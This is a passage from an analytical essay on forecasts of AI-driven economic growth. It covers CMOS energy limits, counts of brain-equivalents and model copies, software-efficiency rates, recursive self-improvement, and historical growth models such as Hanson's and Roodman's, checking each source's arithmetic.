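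Real chips face much tighter limits. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how efficient CMOS chips could become. CMOS is the transistor technology in almost all current processors. Their calculation adds two energy costs for each 4-bit operation:

- **Switching transistors.** A multiplier circuit for 4-bit numbers needs at least 300 transistors or so, of which about 10% switch in a given operation. The number switched is therefore at least 30, and could be as high as 3,000 with the circuits that control the calculation. Each switch needs more energy than Landauer's minimum, probably 10 to 100 times as much, to keep random heat from corrupting the result.
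- **Charging wires.** Signals between transistors travel along tiny wires, and the chip must charge a wire to send a signal. The energy depends on the wire's length, its capacity to hold charge and the square of the voltage. Smaller transistors allow shorter wires, but capacitance per unit of length has hardly changed in over a decade.

The researchers gave each quantity a range of plausible values and drew many random combinations. The central result was 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP per joule for 4-bit arithmetic. Multiplying longer numbers takes disproportionately more circuitry, so they divided this by 16 to get 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP per joule at 16 bits, about 207 times the efficiency of an H100.

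The thousandfold improvement needed for a trillion brain-equivalents per terawatt is therefore about 3.4 times beyond the central limit. That limit is uncertain by a factor of five in either direction (one standard deviation), so CMOS has roughly a one-in-five chance of reaching 10^15 at 16 bits. The estimate is also optimistic in that it leaves out the long wires to external memory. Reading one bit from memory currently takes about 30 times as much energy as a 16-bit operation.

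At the central limit, a trillion new brain-equivalents would draw 3.4 terawatts, about a sixth of today's primary energy. If additions grow 34% a year and machines last three years, the whole stock, including older hardware, would be 2.3 times the latest addition and draw nearly 8 terawatts, or 39% of today's primary energy. With 4-bit arithmetic, it would need only about half a terawatt. Ho and colleagues note that 4-bit precision is in line with estimates for the brain's operations. Whether future programs can work at that precision therefore matters as much as any likely advance in CMOS.

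Efficiency that doubles every 2.7 years would reach the central estimate of the CMOS limit in about 2044. Price-performance could keep improving after that, but electricity would become the main cost. In 2023, an H100 cost $30,000 and used about $3,000 of electricity over five years. If hardware price-performance improves 30% a year for 35 years, hardware with the same computing power will cost about $3. Its electricity will still cost about $15 at the CMOS limit if energy prices stay the same. The total cost would fall about 1,800-fold, compared with 9,700-fold for the hardware alone. Projections that extend the chip-price trend to 2060 leave out this electricity cost.

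### The room that physics leaves

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, consider it very unlikely that physical limits will prevent explosive growth this century. They say that fundamental physics would allow 10^40 FLOP a year on Earth. At about 10^23 FLOP per person per year, a figure they take from Carlsmith, this could support 10^17 virtual workers, or more than ten million for every person alive.

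The figure of 10^40 FLOP a year is consistent with the lower limit for CMOS, which the same two researchers helped to calculate. The higher figure assumes technology far beyond today's, which is reasonable in an argument about fundamental physics. It works out to about 3 × 10^32 FLOP/s. CMOS chips at their central 16-bit limit would need about 10^18 watts for this, roughly 25 times the 4.4 × 10^16 watts of sunlight that Erdil and Besiroglu say reaches the Earth. Hardware at the Landauer limit in the 500-bit example would need only about 1% of that sunlight. A trillion brain-equivalents is 100,000 times smaller than 10^17, so it is well within the physical limit even if CMOS chips could not reach it.

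They make a more cautious argument about resources that people cannot easily produce. Energy use could grow about a thousandfold before it matched incoming sunlight, and built-up land could grow nearly a hundredfold. They calculate that these resources would allow economic output to grow about a hundredfold even without gains in efficiency, which is enough for a period of explosive growth if the transition to full automation takes 20 years or less. They rate it "unlikely" that scarce land, energy or capital would prevent explosive growth, and "very unlikely" that fundamental physics would. Their sunlight figure is an upper limit on the energy people could collect, and it gives little indication of how quickly people could build the equipment to collect it.

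## Whether software should be counted

A brain-equivalent of hardware does a brain's work only if its software gets as much done per FLOP as the brain does. At the central value of 10^15 FLOP/s per brain-equivalent, a program that needs 10^17 FLOP/s to do a brain's work takes a hundred brain-equivalents, while a program that needs only 10^13 lets one brain-equivalent do the work of a hundred brains. No program yet does everything a brain does, so nobody knows which case is closer to the truth.

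### The double-counting error

Dividing the world's FLOP/s by a brain's FLOP/s already assumes software as efficient as the brain, so only gains beyond the brain's efficiency should multiply the count. If the best program for a brain's work needs 10^18 FLOP/s, a thousand times what the brain needs, the 13 million brain-equivalents added in 2025 could do the work of only 13,000 brains. Making the program a thousand times more efficient would raise that to 13 million, which is the original hardware count. Multiplying 13 million by a thousand to get 13 billion would count the same improvement twice.

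The adjusted formula is

software-adjusted brain-equivalents = (FLOP/s ÷ B) × E, with E = B ÷ F

B is the FLOP/s of one brain, as before, and F is the FLOP/s that the software needs to do a brain's work. E is therefore the software's efficiency relative to the brain's. It is 1 when they are equally efficient and below 1 when the software is less efficient.

B cancels, so once a program can do a brain's work, the adjusted count is the world's FLOP/s divided by F, however much computing a brain does. There is also a less obvious way to count software twice. Some of the arguments for a brain estimate below 10^15, such as the redundancy of many neurons, are really reasons to expect programs to do the same work with less computing. Anyone who picks a low estimate for those reasons and then adds a software gain counts that gain twice.

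If software becomes a thousand times as efficient as the brain, a billion brain-equivalents of hardware can do the work of a trillion brains, which moves a path one step. The table shows when yearly additions reach a trillion adjusted brain-equivalents, starting from 10^22 FLOP/s in 2025 and using the central brain estimate.

| Software efficiency relative to the brain (E) | 25% hardware growth | 40% hardware growth |
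|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 2108 | 2080 |
| 1/10 | 2087 | 2066 |
| 1 (the hardware-only count) | 2077 | 2059 |
| 10 | 2066 | 2052 |
| 1,000 | 2046 | 2039 |

If software keeps improving, the denominator of the dating formula includes its yearly gain as well as hardware growth, and B is replaced by the FLOP/s that software needs to do a brain's work in the base year. If that figure starts at 10^18, hardware grows 40% a year and software becomes three times as efficient every year, additions reach an adjusted trillion in about 2038, 21 years before the hardware-only date. Software takes six years to match the brain's efficiency. By 2038 it is about 1,300 times as efficient as the brain, and doing a brain's work takes less than 10^12 FLOP/s, which is a tenth of Carlsmith's low estimate for the brain.

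Whether software can get so far past the brain is an open question. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that humans are unlikely to be near the limit, since they are just the first species on Earth clever enough to do science. They also point out that an AI system able to replace researchers will probably take far more computation to train than a brain uses while growing up. At 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain performs about 6 × 10^23 FLOP in twenty years. AI 2027 put the leading training run of early 2025 at 10^27 FLOP, roughly 1,600 times as much. Software therefore has plenty of room to improve, but most of that improvement would only bring AI up to the brain's efficiency at learning, and such gains do not multiply the count of brain-equivalents.

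### How fast software improves

Researchers usually measure software progress by how quickly the computation needed for a fixed result falls. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), another paper led by Anson Ho, gives the best-known estimate. It covers pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text, from 2012 to 2023. The computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a gain of roughly 3-fold a year. The 95% interval is 5 to 14 months, or gains of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year.

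Later estimates vary widely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several. One is 3.5-fold a year, including everything done to a model after pretraining, and another, by Ho in 2026, is 10-fold. An Epoch AI estimate from December 2025, for the training computation needed to reach a given capability, was about 6-fold, with a range from 1 to 50. In the same month, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, estimated 16- to 60-fold for catch-up progress, meaning how fast the computation needed to match a capability falls after someone has first reached it.

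Efficiency gains also depend on model size. In 2025, Gundlach and colleagues found that pretraining became only 1.5 times as efficient each year for small models and 2.5 times as efficient for the largest. Cunningham and colleagues also report these results.

| Yearly gain | What it measures | Years to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining of small models | 17 |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining of the largest models | 7.5 |
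| 3-fold | Pretraining of language models, 2012–2023 | 6.3 |
| 6-fold (1 to 50) | Training to a given level of capability | 3.9 (from 1.8 to never) |
| 10-fold | Pretraining and all later training | 3.0 |
| 16- to 60-fold | Matching a capability that already exists | 1.7 to 2.5 |

All of these figures concern training, whereas the adjusted count depends on F, the computation needed to run a finished program. There is less evidence on how F has changed. Eth and Davidson cite an OpenAI study in which the computation needed to run image-recognition programs fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017, or 1.8-fold a year. For language models, they cite an informal estimate that the cost of running a model of fixed quality has halved every 3.6 months since late 2021, which is about 10-fold a year. That fall in price also reflects cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. They settle on a doubling of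 efficiency every six months, or 4-fold a year, for both training and running.

Rates that mix hardware and software cause another kind of double counting. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) combine growth in training computation (4.5-fold a year), better training algorithms (3-fold) and improvements after pretraining (another 3-fold, by Anthropic's informal estimate). They conclude that effective training computation is growing more than 30-fold a year. This is a fair summary of what goes into the best models, but multiplying a hardware projection by it would count hardware growth twice, because the 4.5-fold factor is itself hardware growth.

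None of these rates can last until 2060. If software efficiency tripled every year for 35 years, it would increase by a factor of 5 × 10^16. Even if today's programs were a million times less efficient than the brain, software could then do a brain's work with about 20,000 FLOP/s, or one fifty-billionth of an H100's capacity.

Measured progress in software has also depended on growing hardware. Larger computers let researchers run more experiments, and some algorithms help only in very large models. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as far as there is enough training computation to use them, so capability stalls if hardware stops growing, however good the algorithms become. The limits on spending and electricity that will probably slow hardware growth around 2030 could therefore slow software progress too.

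Finally, some programs are already close to their limit. A program that gets half of a chip's possible speed can at most double its speed. Eth and Davidson cite a survey of many families of algorithms, most of them outside AI, in which nearly half had barely improved on large problems in decades.

### Counting copies of a model

Many forecasts skip the brain and count how many copies of an AI model the hardware could run. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition for every active parameter, the parameters being the numbers that the model learned in training. This gives

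FLOP per token = 2 × active parameters

copies per chip = usable FLOP/s ÷ (FLOP per token × tokens per second)

A hypothetical model with 200 billion active parameters uses 4 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so a copy generating ten tokens a second needs 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s. An H100 running at 40% of its rated speed provides 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, enough for 100 copies. The hardware added in 2025 could run 1.3 billion copies.

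That is a hundred copies for every brain-equivalent, but it doesn't make the software a hundred times as efficient as the brain, because the count must first be adjusted for how fast each copy thinks. Eth and Davidson warn that the first systems able to do an expert's research might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of human thought. If they needed a thousand seconds, the 1.3 billion copies would do the work of 1.3 million experts, and E would be 0.1.

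The formula also leaves out memory. To write a token, a chip must read the model's parameters and its notes on the text so far, and every copy needs its own notes. AI 2027 works through an example with a thousand imagined chips, each as fast as 100 H100s, and a model of 10 trillion parameters:

- **Many slow copies.** The parameters take up 5 terabytes of each chip's memory, which leaves room for the notes of 440 copies. Each step reads 16 terabytes, and the chip can read 720 terabytes a second, so every copy gets 45 tokens a second. All the chips together run 440,000 copies.
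- **Few fast copies.** Ten chips share one model and serve only ten copies. Each copy writes 1,350 tokens a second, but there are only 1,000 copies in total.

The fast setting produces about a fifteenth as many tokens overall as the slow one. The slow setting may be too optimistic, because by the formula above it needs about four times the chips' 16-bit speed. Even if the chips run four times as fast in 4-bit arithmetic, it would use all of their capacity.

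The scenario's most quoted figure comes from the same kind of calculation. By the end of 2027, the leading AI company runs about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking at 50 times human speed, or 500 words a second. The copies use roughly a million H100-equivalents, which is 6% of the company's hardware, so each copy runs on about one. At the central value, one brain-equivalent therefore does the thinking of 50 people, and E is 50 even if each copy is no smarter than a person.

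AI 2027's own table lists 600,000 copies running at 430 tokens a second. If a token counts as a word, that is equivalent to the thinking of about 26 million people, half the headline figure. Reaching the headline figure would require every chip to run at its full 8-bit speed. Both figures depend on a large software gain, since the scenario's best model shrinks from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion during 2027 while becoming far more capable.

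MacAskill and Moorhouse claim more broadly that the AI population could grow 25-fold a year. They multiply a 2.5-fold yearly increase in the hardware that runs models by a 10-fold yearly fall in the cost of running a model of given ability. Some of the fall in cost comes from cheaper hardware, which the 2.5 already includes. Removing hardware price-performance gains of 30% to 49% a year leaves 17- to 19-fold growth.

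The claim also assumes that developers use the whole gain to run more copies, but Eth and Davidson point out that they often prefer to build a larger, more capable model. The number of copies of the best model can then grow slowly or even fall, while the number of copies at last year's standard grows rapidly.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument does not require AI labour to grow at the full rate, because human research effort grows less than 5% a year. Once the two were of similar size, even much slower growth in AI labour would soon leave AI doing most of the research. Forethought's newsletter on *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the growth of AI labour at more than 20-fold a year, and says that at half that pace AI could overtake all human researchers and then grow another millionfold within a decade. This is arithmetically correct if "half" means half the number of doublings,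 which is 4.5-fold a year. That is still faster than the 2.5-fold growth of chip additions, so the millionfold growth depends on software continuing to improve for the whole decade.

### Can software progress feed itself?

If AI systems take over software research, better software would provide more AI researchers, which would improve the software further. Eth and Davidson ask whether this loop would speed up or fade if the amount of hardware stayed fixed. Their test uses r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research to date doubles.

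Their simplest example starts with one AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers double efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two AIs. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, the first three take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and efficiency mathematically becomes infinite after eight months.

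Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, because the research needed grows by a factor of 2^(1/r) while the number of researchers doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but if the first doubling took a month, software would still improve about 30-fold in the first year.

For r, Eth and Davidson rely mostly on Epoch AI's estimates. The central estimate is 1.4 for computer vision (with a range of 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, 1.6 for the amount of data needed in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson raise their own estimate to between 1 and 4 to allow for gains that these studies miss, then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because fixed hardware would limit experiments. They consider an acceleration "at least decently likely",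 but the range is compatible with either an acceleration or none, and much of it comes from judgment. It also assumes fixed hardware, whereas hardware grows on every path to 2060, which would make an acceleration more likely.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) doubts that any such acceleration could last. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. New drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from over 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Semiconductor research became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving only because the industry put in far more labour and money. Thorstad argues that machine researchers would face the same decline, because the problems get harder no matter who works on them.

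This is a strong argument against assuming that progress stays easy, but Eth and Davidson's r already includes the decline in research productivity. Their test is whether each improvement adds researchers faster than the next one gets harder to find, which can't be determined from falling productivity alone. Thorstad's own semiconductor example passes the test. Chip capacity doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, or about 21 times, while research effort grew 18-fold, or about four doublings. That gives an r of roughly 5.

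Thorstad's argument is stronger on how long such growth could continue. A small decline compounds into a large one over many rounds, and Eth and Davidson agree that r must eventually fall to zero as software nears its physical limits. Thorstad also argues that one slow step can hold back a whole process. For example, if nine-tenths of a program's running time can be eliminated but the rest cannot be shortened, the program becomes at most ten times faster.

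Training time is one such step. The philosopher Toby Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) that growth cannot become infinite in finite time unless the time for one trip around the loop shrinks towards zero. If every new system needs a two-month training run, this cannot happen, however much the systems improve. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. A 30-fold gain could allow a run that takes a third of the time and trains a system with ten times the effective computation. Ord also notes that most of these models define AI labour as computation multiplied by efficiency, which is the same as the adjusted count. The models therefore describe an explosion in the amount of labour, and give little indication of whether each worker becomes more intelligent.

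Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the loop as it works now, with people still doing much of the research. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. By their calculation, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%. The score rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. That is a compounded gain of 9% a point, so the loop is not yet self-sustaining.

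The gap between 9% and 15% makes the result look more secure than it is. The 15% threshold assumes that software efficiency grows 3-fold a year. With the other inputs unchanged, 6-fold growth would lower it to about 9.4%, and 10-fold growth to about 7.3%, which the loop would already exceed. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold productivity gain is very likely an overestimate. A survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, and even a doubling would mean only 4.4% a point, below all three thresholds. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the effect of each point to keep growing, so the loop could become self-sustaining later.

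### Choosing a count

The hardware-only count is the right one for questions about how many chips factories must make, what the chips cost and how much electricity they use. Better software does not change how much power a given chip draws. The hardware count also suits rules that track or limit AI chips, and comparisons between forecasts, because its unit stays the same from year to year.

Questions about what the machines could do require the adjusted count, such as how many researchers or workers AI could match, how many digital minds could run at once, and how much the economy could produce. For these questions, the hardware-only count assumes that E is 1, which can make it too high or too low. An adjusted projection should give results for several stated values of F or E, as the table of dates does, instead of extending one year's rate of progress for decades.

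Whether software is counted also determines how much the physical limits matter. At today's energy efficiency, the world could not power a trillion brain-equivalents of hardware. If software were a thousand times as efficient as the brain, a billion brain-equivalents of hardware would do the same work with a thousandth of the electricity.

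## Growth rates in singularity scenarios and the historical record

Growth rates in singularity scenarios range from about 20% a year to infinity. Gross world product now grows about 3% a year, which doubles it every 23 years. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, set the threshold for explosive growth at 30% a year, ten times the present rate. His colleague Ajeya Cotra set a slightly lower threshold, 20% to 30%, for what she calls transformative AI. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that the world economy could come to double in weeks. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, reserves the word "singularity" for infinite change in a finite time. Kurzweil based his date of 2045 on an amount of hardware rather than a growth rate.

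Doubling times make these rates easier to compare:

doubling time = ln(2) / ln(1 + yearly growth)

At 20% a year, the economy doubles every 3.8 years, and at 30% every 2.6 years.

### How a curve reaches infinity

Exponential growth adds the same percentage every year, so every doubling takes equally long. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage itself rises in proportion to the size of the economy. The formula is

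output = A / (T − t)

where t is the date, T is a fixed date in the future and A is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is 1 / (T − t), which rises as T approaches. In this example, two economies start at 100 and both double in the first 20 years, and T is year 40.

| Year | Exponential economy | Hyperbolic economy | Time to the hyperbolic economy's next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 20 years |
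| 20 | 200 | 200 | 10 years |
| 30 | 283 | 400 | 5 years |
| 35 | 336 | 800 | 2.5 years |
| 39 | 386 | 4,000 | 6 months |

The hyperbolic economy's doublings take 20, 10, 5, 2.5 years and so on. These times sum to 40 years, so in theory the economy doubles infinitely many times before year 40.

Hutter describes a hardware version of the software loop in which each doubling comes sooner than the last. If computing speed doubles after every two years of research, and the researchers are machines that think as fast as their hardware allows, speed becomes infinite after four years. Hutter expects the laws of physics to prevent this, but thinks computers could improve enough before reaching those limits to reasonably approximate a singularity.

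### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) describes economic history as a few long periods of exponential growth with jumps between them. It fits two models to 54 estimates of world product going back two million years. The first model adds up four exponential curves. The second combines three curves and lets each new way of producing either replace the old one quickly or blend with it slowly.

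| Era | Doubling time, four curves | Doubling time, three curves | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 224,000 years | 0.0003% |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years | 0.08% |
| Unnamed, from about 1730 | 58 years | none | 1.2% |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years | 4.7% or 11.6% |

Hanson estimates the next doubling time by assuming that the next jump will be about as large as one of the earlier ones. In the three-curve version, past jumps shortened the doubling time roughly 150- to 240-fold. Dividing the current doubling time of 6.3 years by those factors gives 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In the four-curve version, the jumps range from about 4-fold to 270-fold, so the next doubling time could be between 18 days and 4 years. Doubling every 4 years means growing 19% a year, which would not count as explosive.

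The two versions fit the data almost equally well, with average errors of 1.7% and 1.8%. The estimate of weeks therefore depends on treating the industrial revolution as one large, slow jump instead of two smaller ones. Hanson prefers the three-curve version, but it did worse when he tested both using only data up to 1900. It predicted that world product would grow 22-fold in the twentieth century, while the four-curve version predicted 35-fold. The actual figure was 37-fold.

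More recent growth also counts against the three-curve version. It puts the midpoint of the move from farming to industry in 2020, so growth should then have been halfway between the two eras' rates, at about 5.7% a year. But world output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of 3.7% a year. If the industrial era is not heading for a doubling time of 6.3 years, the calculation that gives a later doubling time of weeks uses the wrong starting value.

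Hanson gave a simpler version in *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum. He argued that farming made growth about 250 times as fast and industry made it about 60 times as fast again, so after a similar jump, an economy that now doubles every 15 years would soon double in "a week to a month". But 15 years divided by 250 is three weeks, and divided by 60 is three months. Getting a week to a month requires starting from the 6.3-year doubling time in the three-curve version.

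The date of the next jump is even less certain than its size. Hanson assumed that the industrial era would last for about as many doublings as an earlier era. The four-curve version gave dates from 1963 to 2162, depending on which earlier era he used. The three-curve version gave 1976, 1996 and 2072, and the first two had passed without a jump. Hanson claims little certainty for any of this. In the abstract of another version of the paper, he writes that the record only "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century.

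### Roodman's accelerating curve

David Roodman, also of Open Philanthropy, fitted one continuously accelerating curve instead. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, used estimates of gross world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The series begins at $1.6 billion, which is 4 million people times a subsistence income of $400 a year, and ends at about $74 trillion in the same 1990 dollars. His curve is a power law, close kin to the hyperbola:

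output = A / (T − t)^k

Roodman's figures for future years imply that k is about 1.8. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) found a k of 2 for the period up to 1973. In that model, population grows hyperbolically and each person's surplus output rises in proportion to population, so total surplus output rises with the square of population.

Because wars, plagues and inventions make growth irregular, Roodman added random shocks to the model and ran 10,000 simulated futures from 2019. The median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* calculates from this that the model gives a 50% chance of passing the 30% threshold by 2043. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2026) still reports a median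 year of 2047.

In Roodman's model, the chance that no explosion ever happens is 1 in 10^69. That figure accounts for random events and errors in the model's parameters, but not for the chance that the model has the wrong form. Roodman's own checks suggest that the form is at least partly wrong. When he fitted the model only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 came out at the 95th percentile of its predictions. Similar checks for 1870 and 1913 also put output above the 90th percentile, so the economy grew faster in the nineteenth century than the model could explain. All four data points since 1990 were lower than the model predicted. On the smooth power-law curve, the world economy should be growing about 9% a year in 2026, three times its actual rate.

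Roodman does not expect infinite output. Inventions take time to spread, and a calculation in fixed time steps, however short, produces enormous numbers but never infinity. He takes the infinity as a sign that the model stops working before the date when it predicts infinite output, because something it leaves out begins to matter. When he added natural resources that a growing economy uses up, the simulated explosion turned into a collapse. He concludes that the world economy is unstable over long periods and could spike or plunge.

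Earlier curves like this one reached infinity too soon. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted one to world population and, apparently as a joke, dated infinite population to Friday, 13 November 2026. The population growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 (a doubling every 33 years) and has since halved. Hanson's best hyperbolic fit to world output reached infinity in 2004. The *Superintelligence Reading Group*, a 2014 discussion series on Nick Bostrom's book, noted that the trend of the thousand years to 1950 would have led to an infinite economy in the late twentieth century. The fits to world output use different data and formulas, but those that include more of the decades since 1950 give later dates.

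### Slower growth since the middle of the twentieth century

*Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth* (2015) finds that world output grew hyperbolically from AD 1000 until about 1955, meaning that 1 divided by output fell along a straight line. Output then moved to a slower path that is now roughly exponential. Hanson also found little sign of acceleration in the data for 1950 to 2003, despite the new technology of those years. According to Davidson, output per person in the leading economies has grown about 2% a year since 1900, doubling every 35 years, and recent figures suggest a slowdown if anything.

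The economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of a singularity in a 2015 paper. He reasoned that machines would first have to replace human labour faster and faster, which should leave traces in ordinary statistics:

- **Productivity.** If the economy produces more with less labour, productivity growth should rise. It had been weak for a long time.
- **Unemployment.** If machines displace workers faster than new jobs appear, unemployment should rise steadily. Nordhaus found no systematic rise.

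Productivity is a better sign of faster automation than unemployment, which can stay low because displaced workers often find other jobs. Hanson points out that machines have so far mostly raised the incomes of other workers. Both results also predate the current generation of AI.

Tests such as Nordhaus's could give more warning of some kinds of singularity than of others. In an example by Hanson, a new growth mode becomes noticeable in 2041. It raises the growth rate by less than 0.4% of its previous value in 2040 and by 6% in 2041, which would turn growth of 3% into about 3.2%. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. Nordhaus's tests would detect nothing until 2041, and perhaps not even then. They would work much better if growth rose gradually over a couple of decades.

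Defenders of the long-run trend attribute the slowdown to smaller families. According to Davidson, until about 1880 a richer world supported more people, who had more ideas and made the world richer still. Then families began to have fewer children as incomes rose, and growth stopped accelerating. AI systems that could do people's work might restore this feedback loop, since a richer world could build more of them. Roodman adds that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, and that nobody can yet tell whether this one is permanent or will last a century or so.

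This explanation makes the slowdown compatible with a later explosion, but it also removes most of the reason to expect one in 2047. If growth accelerated because population did, the old curve doesn't predict when growth will accelerate again. That would depend on when machines can replace people, which cannot be estimated from medieval data. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that even if machines can replace people, explosive growth depends on a knife-edge condition, since slightly diminishing returns to machines would eventually bring growth back to normal.

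### How much the old data can bear

Nobody measured world product before about 1800. Most people lived close to subsistence, so researchers estimate output mainly from population, and the population figures are also uncertain. Roodman quotes Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose figures are widely used, on their methods: "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." For the foraging era, Hanson has only two population estimates from before 10,000 BCE, of about 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BCE.

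Data this poor can still show that growth has sped up. If the usual figure of 4 million people in 10,000 BCE were off by a factor of ten in either direction, the doubling time for foragers would be between about 170,000 and 380,000 years instead of 230,000, and growth under farming would still be far faster.

Poor data matter more for the shape of the curve. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* points out that the much faster growth of the last two centuries could come from either continuous acceleration or the start of a new growth mode. The 2015 hyperbola does not allow for a jump, and its creator believes the industrial revolution did not change the path of growth. Roodman's checks, however, suggest that growth in the nineteenth century did depart from its earlier pattern.

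The past seventy years of steady growth are strong evidence that acceleration has stopped if growth accelerates continuously, but little evidence about whether another jump is coming if growth comes in modes, because steady growth is normal within a mode.

A theory of jumps in growth rates has few cases to draw on. The human economy has had two jumps, or three if one counts the unnamed era after 1730. Hanson adds another by comparing foraging with the growth of animal brains, which is not economic growth. The reading group's organiser also noted that there is no generally accepted explanation of what made farming and industry special, so nobody can check whether the conditions for another jump are in place. Hanson replies that it would be foolish to confidently expect past patterns to continue, but also foolish to ignore them, because there is little else to go on.

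Davidson's figures provide a simple test of the extrapolation. Yearly growth first exceeded 0.03% in about 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, so the doubling time fell from 2,300 years to 230 and then 23. The first tenfold increase in the growth rate took 6,400 years and the second about 500. If the third had shortened in the same proportion, it would have taken about 40 years, and growth would have reached 30% in the 1940s. Davidson argues more modestly that growth rates have risen greatly before, so it would be strange to rule out another rise. He gives more weight to recent data for the near future and more to the long trend for later decades, and calls explosive growth by 2100 "plausible but far from certain". Cotra's draft estimates were higher, with about a 50% chance by 2050 and 80% by 2100 of AI that drives growth of 20% to 30%.

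### What economists expected

In the most recent comprehensive survey Davidson found, experts predicted much slower growth up to 2100. Their mean estimate for growth in world output per person was 2.1% a year, a doubling every 33 years. Each thought it 90% likely that average growth would stay below 5%, a rate that doubles output every 14 years.

The survey is weak evidence about growth under advanced AI, because its organisers didn't ask about that. They showed respondents growth rates for the twentieth century but not the longer acceleration, and did not ask about outcomes that respondents considered less than 10% likely. The experts also rated their own expertise at only about 6 out of 10. Roodman's 2026 paper describes a similar forecast as reasonable for anyone who reasons from present conditions. With population growth slowing and poorer countries catching up, world economic growth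 would settle at 2.5% a year or less, so output would double every 28 years at best.

### From modest gains to an intelligence explosion

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, collected five published views of AI's effect on the economy and turned each into a path for world output per person. They started from the 1950 to 2024 trend of 2.07% growth a year.

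The lowest path uses the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add a total of roughly 0.9% to 1.6% to American output over ten years. The next uses a 2023 Goldman Sachs forecast that widespread AI use would add 7% to world output over a decade. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh modelled artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which can do almost any intellectual task that a person can. In their baseline scenario, machines take over all work within 20 years and growth settles at 18% a year. The fastest path follows Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, who wrote that growth could reach 30% a year or more by the end of the 2020s.

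The table puts these scenarios next to the other rates, in order of speed.

| Scenario | Yearly growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Trend of 1950–2024 | 2.07% | 34 years |
| Modest gains (Acemoglu) | 2.19% | 32 years |
| Widespread adoption (Goldman Sachs) | 2.74%, for ten years | 26 years |
| AGI within 20 years (Korinek and Suh) | 18% | 4.2 years |
| Transformative AI (Cotra) | 20% to 30% | 2.6 to 3.8 years |
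| Explosive growth (Davidson) | 30% or more | 2.6 years or less |
| Intelligence explosion (Aschenbrenner) | 30% or more | 2.6 years or less |
| Economy as fast as computer progress (Hutter) | 41% to 59% | 1.5 to 2 years |
| Next growth mode (Hanson, 2008) | 4,000-fold or more | a week to a month |

In the fifth view, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. This view has no doubling time. Yudkowsky says growth "stays at 5%/year" until that happens, so on this view economic statistics would give almost no warning.

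In O'Neill and colleagues' figures, the first three rows are growth per person, while Korinek and Suh's 18% and Aschenbrenner's 30% are growth in total output. World population grows about 0.9% a year, so total output would grow about 3.1% a year with Acemoglu's gains and 3.6% with Goldman Sachs's, doubling every 23 and 20 years. The difference between growth per person and total growth hardly matters at 30%. The lowest path also applies an estimate for the United States to the whole world. Aschenbrenner's 30% is the low end of his forecast, because the passage O'Neill and colleagues quote continues with "quite possibly multiple doublings a year", and two doublings a year would be growth of 300%.

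The published estimates have a gap between about 3% and 18%, which O'Neill and colleagues attribute to the studies' different assumptions. The low estimates cover AI roughly as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and allow for slow adoption. The high ones assume that AGI arrives and replaces human labour. Because the two groups mostly describe different scenarios, averaging them would give a rate that matches none of the estimates.

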